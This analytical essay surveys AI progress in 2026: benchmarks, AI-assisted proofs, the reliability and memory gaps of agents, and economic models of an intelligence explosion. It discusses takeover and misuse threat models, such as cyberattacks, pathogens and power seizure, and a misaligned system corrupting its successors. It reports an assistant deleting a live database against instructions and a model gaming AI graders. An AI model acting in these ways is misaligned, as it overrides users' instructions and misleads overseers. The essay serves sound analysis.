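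Naam is right about the level of the time horizon on real work. A METR-style curve fitted roughly to OpenAI's figures puts the 50% horizon at about two hours in October, far below the 16 hours or more that METR found for Mythos Preview in the spring. His case about the speed of growth is weaker. The same rough fit gives a little under one hour for March, so the horizon on real work more than doubled in seven months. Naam bases his claim on the 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts he criticises had predicted. Two points can't settle how fast the horizon is growing, especially when OpenAI itself estimates both the length of the tasks and the success rate. But they suggest that AI systems can handle much longer tasks in tidy tests than in messy real work, and that they are improving at real work too.

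### Three other measures

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the superintelligence sceptic François Chollet. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

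In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses, the programs that surround a model during a test, and published both scores on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available during a long game. Only the 62.7% is comparable with other companies' scores. The difference between the two scores shows how much a harness can add, not progress over time. The higher score also matters for judging danger, since anyone putting a model to serious use would give it the best harness available. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

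FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a test from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its problems are research-level, and a computer can check the answers. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and later solved the one problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but these corrections cannot explain most of the rise. Epoch has declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer separate the best models.

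The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around saturation by combining many tests. A statistical model estimates how difficult each test is and how able each AI model is, so Epoch can compare models that were given different tests. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The top score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that, on Anthropic's version of the index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier. Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 is large, but points on the index don't correspond to any particular amount of work done or influence gained.

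### The mathematics of 2026

An unsolved problem is a more convincing test, because the model cannot have seen the answer, but someone has to check that the problem really is unsolved. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder reports in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* that the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

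The next claims were much stronger. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. A rival group was working on its own proof, and Scientific American (2026) reported that sorting out the differences would take time. One of the rivals also suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which the company denied.

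The status of the Navier–Stokes solution is less clear than the publicity suggested. Understanding AI treats the problem as solved (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*), but Eisenstadt and Metz wrote in November only that AI may have solved Navier–Stokes (*Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution of their own.

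On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Hindustan Times reports in *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* that they cover hundreds of problems and include advances related to three of the remaining Millennium problems. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

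One of the October results concerned the Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The points where the zeta function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the zeros other than the negative even integers lie on a single vertical line. Mathematicians had already proved this for at least 41.6% of those other zeros, according to a note by Anthropic. OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps them within a narrower strip around the line. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that he never expected to see even this in his lifetime.

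Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, written as 17 million lines of Lean. He had found it with an internal version of Claude. The volunteers who maintain Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics, certified it the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Because a very long program could easily prove something slightly different, two independent tools then confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the argument. Two of these checkers have themselves been mathematically proved to be unable to accept a false proof.

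This is about as thorough as verification gets. The certificate covers the original hypothesis but not the generalised version, which Alpöge also claims to have proved. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, as IBTimes Australia reports in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the institute that awards the million dollars has not decided whether its rules allow a prize. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, which should make it easier to understand. Alessandro Maria Masullo's rival proof, written without AI, is more than 900 pages long and still unfinished.

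It is harder to establish how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Alpöge, whom Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that he chose the approach and guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He works for Anthropic, which had gone public that same week. His employer's interests cannot affect whether the proof passes a proof checker, but they are a reason for some caution about his account of who did what. In any case, he does not say that Claude picked the problem and solved it alone.

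### Whether "narrow" still fits

Frontier models are no longer narrow AI. GPT-6 Astra can learn unfamiliar games, solve research-level mathematics, and draft letters. But the evidence does not show that such models match skilled people across most kinds of mental work, as general AI would. They are broad systems with very uneven abilities. Astra's successor also fits this description. Zvi finds in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wants.

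People disagree sharply about how far AI's ability in mathematics will carry over to other work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding.

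These positions conflict less than they seem, because Yudkowsky's claim covers only what someone can test. The record supports that claim. Scores on checkable tasks in both games and mathematics have risen from almost nothing to near the maximum within about a year. Breaking into a computer is also easy to check, because the attacker either gets in or does not. But his claim does not cover some of the work of building better AI, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, and models did poorly at a task of that kind in METR's November results.

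The limit can move, since Lean made long proofs checkable by computer and people may build similar checks for other fields. Where no exact check exists, developers can use other models as judges, but a model may then learn to produce whatever the judge rates highly. Zvi describes Astra 6.2 as very good at producing work that scores well with an AI grader, whether or not it is what the user intended.

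So the mathematical results are strong evidence about technical work with quick and reliable feedback, but weak evidence about other kinds of work. A takeover would require planning a long campaign among people who may resist it, where feedback is slow and ambiguous, and a model could have little ability to do this even if it could prove the Riemann Hypothesis.

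## What today's systems lack

Today's frontier models do best at computer work that someone can check quickly. Most of their weaknesses are in reliability over many steps, retaining what they learn after training, judgement on open-ended problems, and physical work. A superintelligence would have to overcome the first three because they involve mental work. A system could be superintelligent without physical skill, but it could not keep control of the world without machines or people to do physical work for it.

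### Reliability over many steps

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99^100), and it finishes 1,000 steps without one about once in 23,000 attempts. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this kind of calculation to argue that language models were doomed, because every word they generate adds another chance of error.

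The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that a single one is fatal. Suppose instead that an agent notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes. If e is the chance of a mistake at each step, its chance of finishing n steps is

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of its mistakes will complete a 100-step task 90% of the time and a 1,000-step task 37% of the time. It can take ten times as many steps as an agent that corrects none, with the same rate of success. Programming agents benefit most, because a failed test reveals a mistake immediately. Repair doesn't help when a mistake looks like success or can't be undone. In 2025, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database against its instructions.

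Reliability is also why a time horizon depends so heavily on the success rate used to define it. If an agent's risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. The measured gap can be wider. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, because the model could do some very long tasks but failed at some short ones.

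Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more capable. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model tried every task five times. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were.

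The overall reliability score rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. Most agents handled tool failures, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would be right, but on the general assistant tasks they were hardly any better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

The consistency score can be misleading. If a model goes from always failing a task to succeeding four times in five, it becomes far more useful, but its score drops from 1 to 0.36. Still, Rabanser and colleagues are right that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but unfit to work alone.

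How much unreliability would hinder a takeover depends largely on whether the system can try again. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but a 3% chance of succeeding all five times. Unreliability is therefore a real obstacle to a secret campaign in which one blunder would alert everybody, but a much smaller obstacle to probing thousands of computers for a way in.

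### Learning that lasts after training

Developers normally stop adjusting a model's parameters when training ends. After that, the model can use any text in its input, including notes from earlier work, but it doesn't learn from experience as an employee does.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI, which it defines as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The researchers took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, made each worth 10 points, and scored two models on tasks based on human intelligence tests.

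| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

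The project's website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the profile is out of date, and today's models would probably score higher on reasoning and vision. A total can also hide weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescored the same results with methods that include the geometric mean, which multiplies scores together, so one score near zero makes the whole result low. On the four parts of working memory, for example, GPT-5 scored 100%, 0%, 25% and 50%. The ordinary average is 44%, while the geometric mean is about 2%, with a tiny number replacing the zero. The geometric mean suits a system that has to work alone, but it is too harsh where a person or another program can make up for the weakness.

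Developers try to fill the memory gap with long inputs, saved notes and search tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and doubt they will be enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. *Continual Learning*, a blog post on the same problem, gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week.

The workarounds have had mixed results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.8 and two rival models a scratchpad for lessons learned while they played a complex board game. None had improved after 30 trials. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, solved nearly all the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 with the help of a harness. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, says the harness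 improved the model's memory but that this learning lasts for only one session.

A system that could not build on months of experience would struggle to run a company, let alone outwit a government. But developers can retrain a model on records of its work, and every copy of the retrained model then benefits from that experience. No human workforce can share experience so completely. If retraining became cheap and continuous, memory could change from a weakness of AI systems to an advantage over people.

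### Judgement on open-ended problems

It is hard to test whether a model can choose a promising approach, or notice that one has failed, because there is no answer key. Kirgis and colleagues therefore gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

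One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments, and web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only with things like passwords and a bug in the agent software. But the human reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

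The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the human researchers'. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tested six approaches, mostly on artificial data, and abandoned them all within 14 hours. Although it had 110 hours left, it tried no new approach and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both agents could ask another AI to review their drafts, and over fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, they saw most of the same failures, although this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

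In a survey before the experiment, most of the project's collaborators expected the agents to fail for lack of creativity and judgement, which is roughly what happened. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering also predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors they could not resolve, but the agents did not.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers are also known to doubt that runaway superintelligence is near, which they disclose, and the study did not include GPT-6 Astra. The papers still look too poor to publish, but these limits are a reason not to generalise too far. There is also evidence of better judgement in simpler settings. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems sometimes predict more accurately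 than human experts which research ideas will work. A model may be able to compare ideas well when asked but still fail to do so when running a project alone.

A superintelligence would need this kind of judgement constantly, because there are no tested procedures for problems that no person has solved. A system trying to take control would need it too, because its opponents would change their behaviour and it would have to work out which parts of its plan no longer made sense.

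### Physical work

Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement and touch out of their score because they want to measure minds. Robots lag behind language models partly because of their training data. Language models could learn from the enormous amount of text people had already written, but nobody had recorded the forces and movements of billions of hands at work. Robots can collect such data themselves, but they do it slowly and break things. Simulations are faster, but skills learned in them may fail in a real kitchen.

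Some of the difficulty is in understanding the physical world. In Meta's IntPhys 2 test, a model watches videos and judges whether the events are physically plausible. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that the best models at the time did only slightly better than chance. That result is a year old, and passing the test would not show that a system could perform a physical task such as folding a shirt.

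Even a complete solution would take time to spread. A developer can copy a robot's software in seconds, but someone has to build each body. Until there are enough capable robots, an AI system would depend on human workers, who could refuse.

### Whether present methods can close the gap

Some sceptics think more training of the same kind will not remove these weaknesses, because they come from the way developers build today's models. François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills. On this view, skill at a particular task is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough training data can produce it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, argues that neural networks do badly on cases unlike their training data, and recommends combining them with explicit rules and logic. LeCun thinks that a system needs a world model,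 an internal picture of how the physical world behaves, and that learning to predict text will not provide one.

LeCun's predictions have done poorly. Reasoning models write far longer answers than the chatbots of 2023 and get more of them right, because they can correct themselves. He also said in 2022 that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but later chatbots answered such questions easily. The results from IntPhys 2 are better evidence for his view.

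The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen a great deal since 2022, when Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. Five new records were set between December 2025 and June 2026. In Marcus's defence, some of the most impressive mathematics of 2026 paired a language model with a proof checker based on formal logic, which is close to the combination he recommends.

Chollet based the ARC-AGI tests on his idea, and they are meant to reward learning over memory. Language models did poorly on the first version for about five years, until reasoning models solved most of it. The third version remained difficult for about six months. R&D World reports that ARC Prize called Astra's result a step-function change but not proof of AGI, because the games are bounded and deterministic. That caution is fair, since a real organisation has no fixed rules to discover. But each time models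 solve a test of this kind, it becomes harder to believe that they cannot learn anything new.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* goes further than most critics by claiming that language models have made no progress on problems such as planning, continual learning, generalisation and reliability. But Rabanser and colleagues found a little progress on reliability, and Astra's success at unfamiliar games is hard to explain without some generalisation. The claim is much closer to the truth for continual learning.

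Khoja and Hiscott make the optimistic case by estimating how large an advance it would take to close each gap. They expect ordinary engineering to close most of them, because scores are already rising. On one set of spatial reasoning tasks, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. Some apparent failures of reasoning may be failures to perceive the images, since top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when the puzzles were described in writing. Khoja and Hiscott think that only lasting memory needs a breakthrough, perhaps on the scale of the one that produced reasoning models.

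Their argument works best for abilities that the definition measures. The definition barely measures judgement over a week-long research project, so a model might score close to 100 and still fail as the agents in Kirgis's experiment did.

Training data is another point of dispute. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, reinforcement learning eases the shortage because models generate their own data as they attempt problems. This is much harder in biology, where feedback may require a slow and expensive experiment. It is harder still for research judgement, because developers would need an automatic reviewer that could recognise good work. The AI reviewer in Kirgis's experiment rejected every draft, but all the drafts were bad, so the experiment did not test whether it would accept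 a good one.

The optimists have made mistakes too, often about timing. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. A commenter in the forum discussion *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* pointed out that six months later this wasn't true even at Anthropic. By May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, AI was writing more than 80% of the company's approved code, so the forecast was wrong about the date but much closer on the general direction than it had looked.

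Other forecasts cannot be checked yet. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 on the AGI scale by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* predicts the opposite in its title.

The evidence does not settle whether present methods will succeed at judgement or lasting memory, where progress so far is weakest. Several confident claims that these methods would fail have turned out wrong.

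### What uneven ability means for power

An AI system doesn't need every human skill to be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. One such system could plan and carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids or banks. Another could engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. A system could have superhuman skill at breaking into computers and still be unable to judge a research project or remember what happened last week.

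People can also make up for what a system lacks. A group that wanted to seize power using AI could supply the judgement, the memory of earlier work and the physical labour. A company replacing most of its staff could keep a few experienced employees to fill the same gaps. Today's shortfalls are therefore a stronger argument against an AI takeover without human help than against a few people ruling through AI or against gradual disempowerment.

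Uneven ability can also help people. Chan and colleagues suggest that society would have more time to respond if AI became superhuman in fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it became superhuman in general. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly allow for AI that improves quickly at narrow technical work but only a little at the broader tasks that determine most of its effect on the world.

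That extra time could end suddenly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest parts. If a system were already very good at planning, programming and persuasion and lacked only a lasting memory, adding one would raise its score on their scale by at most 10 points, but could greatly increase what it could do on its own.

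## How AI could speed up its own improvement

The idea that machines could improve themselves faster and faster goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes Good's claim that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

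Good was too confident, because his argument gives a reason to expect each machine to be better than the last but no reason to expect the gains to stay large. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the second manages only 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is a better designer than the one before, but the series levels off about 21% above the first machine because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the designers' ability to find them. Cunningham and colleagues point out this missing step and add that the series could also stall if the designers run short of something other than intelligence, such as computing power.

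### Self-rewriting code and automated research

Nobody knows how to make one of today's models much cleverer by editing its billions of numbers directly. This makes them poorly suited to the kind of self-improvement described in popular accounts, where a program reads its own code and rewrites it. An agent can rewrite the harness around the model, which may help, but Ord expects the gains to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

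In the more likely loop, AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They might find a training method that needs less computing, write faster code for the chips, or design better practice problems for reinforcement learning. The company uses the results to train a new model, which does the next round of research. Parts of this loop are several years old. Ord mentions that researchers used AI in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, a basic operation in neural networks. More recently, according to Chan and colleagues, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

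The loop could become powerful because a company can run many copies of an AI that does research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on work that would take a human researcher a day, so those computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, but even the low end is far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes AI that matches top researchers and costs no more to run than today's models, and no such AI exists yet.

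Most analysis of the loop concerns software. A company can put a better model to work on research almost as soon as it has one, while better chips take years of design, factory construction and manufacturing. Analysts therefore usually ask how far progress could speed up if the number of chips stayed the same.

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Automating machine design would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, though I. J. Good treated it as if it would, and many people still do. AI research is fully automatable once AI can improve AI at least as well as human researchers can, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people at that point, because of regulation or because they are slow to change. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when the number of chips and human researchers stops growing. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration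 large enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for a mathematical case in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time, so an economist who rejects an "explosion" in this sense may still expect very rapid progress.

Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee acceleration. Millions of AI researchers might make one large advance and then slow down as they used up the good ideas. Acceleration could also begin before full automation if AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, but it could stop when progress is only two or three times as fast.

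Acceleration would leave people less time to stop a takeover. Chan and colleagues also note that AI could speed up some threats more than the defences against them. It might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Ord adds that a single misaligned system could corrupt all its successors through this loop of self-improvement.

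### The condition for acceleration

Economists analyse the loop with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it has the form

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a company's AI does on a given set of chips. The left side is how fast A increases, L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster discovery gets when more researchers work at once. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

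With a fixed number of human researchers, A grows more and more slowly in percentage terms, because β drags it down. But if AI does the research, doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. L is then proportional to A, and replacing L with A in the equation gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as A rises only if λ is larger than β. Economists usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. At r = 1.5, doubling the effort makes the software 2.8 times as efficient, which provides more than enough extra AI researchers for the next doubling of effort. At r = 0.7, it makes the software only 1.6 times as efficient, so the next doubling takes longer.

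The table works this out for β = 0.5, with a first doubling of efficiency that takes 12 months.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of λ | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Time for each doubling, relative to the last | 1.11 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Time for the ninth doubling | 28 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Time for all nine doublings | 14 years | 9 years | 5 years |

At r = 1.5, doubling times shrink so fast that efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 75 months, which cannot happen in reality. Every task needs some minimum of computation, and as software approaches that minimum, improvements must become harder to find and r must fall below 1. Progress is also limited because some research steps have to be done in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

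But a limit on efficiency does not by itself prevent an explosion, because progress could become very fast before reaching it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models the loop after full automation and assumes that efficiency can improve by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion. These are guesses, because nobody knows where the limits are. In the r = 1.5 column, a millionfold gain takes 20 doublings and arrives after 73 months, about two months before the point where efficiency would become infinite, which is impossible. By then each doubling takes less than two weeks.

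An r below 1 can also be misleading, because it describes the long-run trend and leaves out the initial effect of automation, which could be very disruptive even if progress later slows. If AI suddenly increased research labour a hundredfold in the r = 0.7 case, progress would at first be five times as fast (100^0.35) and then gradually slow. It would return to its original pace after about 15 doublings, which would take under eight years instead of 15.

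The model also leaves out intelligence. It counts how many AI researchers a company can run, and treats a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025) remark in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. If greater intelligence produces ideas that no number of weaker researchers could find, the model underestimates the feedback loop. But intelligence may improve more slowly than efficiency, which would make the model too optimistic.

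### Estimates of r

Diminishing returns are severe in most fields. Keeping up the pace of progress in computer chips, farming and drug development has taken more and more researchers. To find out whether AI software is different, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used existing estimates of how fast software in each field had become more efficient, and measured research effort by the number of papers published each year. For example, if efficiency doubled six times while total research effort doubled four times, r would be 1.5.

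The central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which covers both a rapid slowdown and a very sharp acceleration.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth after late 2022. Each year the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train. Computing made up roughly two thirds of research spending, so they gave it two thirds of the weight when measuring research effort. On those figures, research effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, so r is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

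Neither method is reliable. A count of papers about language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique from computer vision that language models now depend on. OpenAI's figures leave out the academic research that the company draws on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it might raise r. Chan and colleagues describe an error that could work the other way. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements bring large gains only with a lot of it. Some of the progress attributed to software may therefore have come partly from more chips.

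Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would become if r stayed at these levels after full automation. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central values gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, reaching that speed takes about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

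One input, a λ of 1.40, is unusually high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. But lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same only lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The result depends far more on r staying well above 1 and on no other bottleneck slowing progress.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

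Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, while people still do much of the research. They measure AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and follow a small improvement around the loop:

1. Software becomes 1% more efficient.
2. This raises the capability of new models by about 0.065 points.
3. The more capable models raise research productivity by some percentage per point.
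4. The extra research makes software more efficient again, by about 1% for each 1% of extra research effort.

The loop returns more than the original 1% only if each point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

Each point appears to raise productivity by less than 15%. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported in a company survey that a recent model made them about four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. At 15% a point, the gain would have been about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, because the engineers were judging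 their own work.

This is fairly good evidence that self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress had not yet begun in that period. It is weaker evidence about the latest models, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect per point is growing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 15% threshold is also rough, because it assumes that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling each year, and the companies publish too little about their research spending for anyone to check this.

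### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so even twenty million automated researchers would have to share a limited number of chips, and they might spend much of their time waiting to use them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models, while most of the rest went into experiments.

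How much this would slow them down depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using changes in the price of computing relative to researchers' pay. If a company responds to cheaper computing by using much more of it and fewer researchers, computing and researchers can probably replace each other. Their data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it remains possible if small experiments are enough. More efficient algorithms would not remove the problem in the first case, because they would make the experiments and the largest runs more efficient by the same factor.

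Ho and Whitfill use a simple model in which computing contributes two thirds of research effort. Adding AI researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed increases only the other third. This divides r by three and puts all their estimates of it below 1. The highest falls from 1.9 to about 0.6.

Even with a bottleneck, progress could speed up a great deal. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a formula in which researchers and computing power cannot fully replace each other. Under one setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. At that pace, a year of progress would take about 12 days. In the comments, its author accepted an argument that the simplest version of the formula is too pessimistic. According to that argument, the ratio of researchers to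 computing power has changed so much that, if this version were right, one of the two should already have become a hard limit. He found the argument less convincing if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives some reason to think that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and test. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, fits this pattern, since it brings large gains with a lot of computing and small ones with little. However, researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better.

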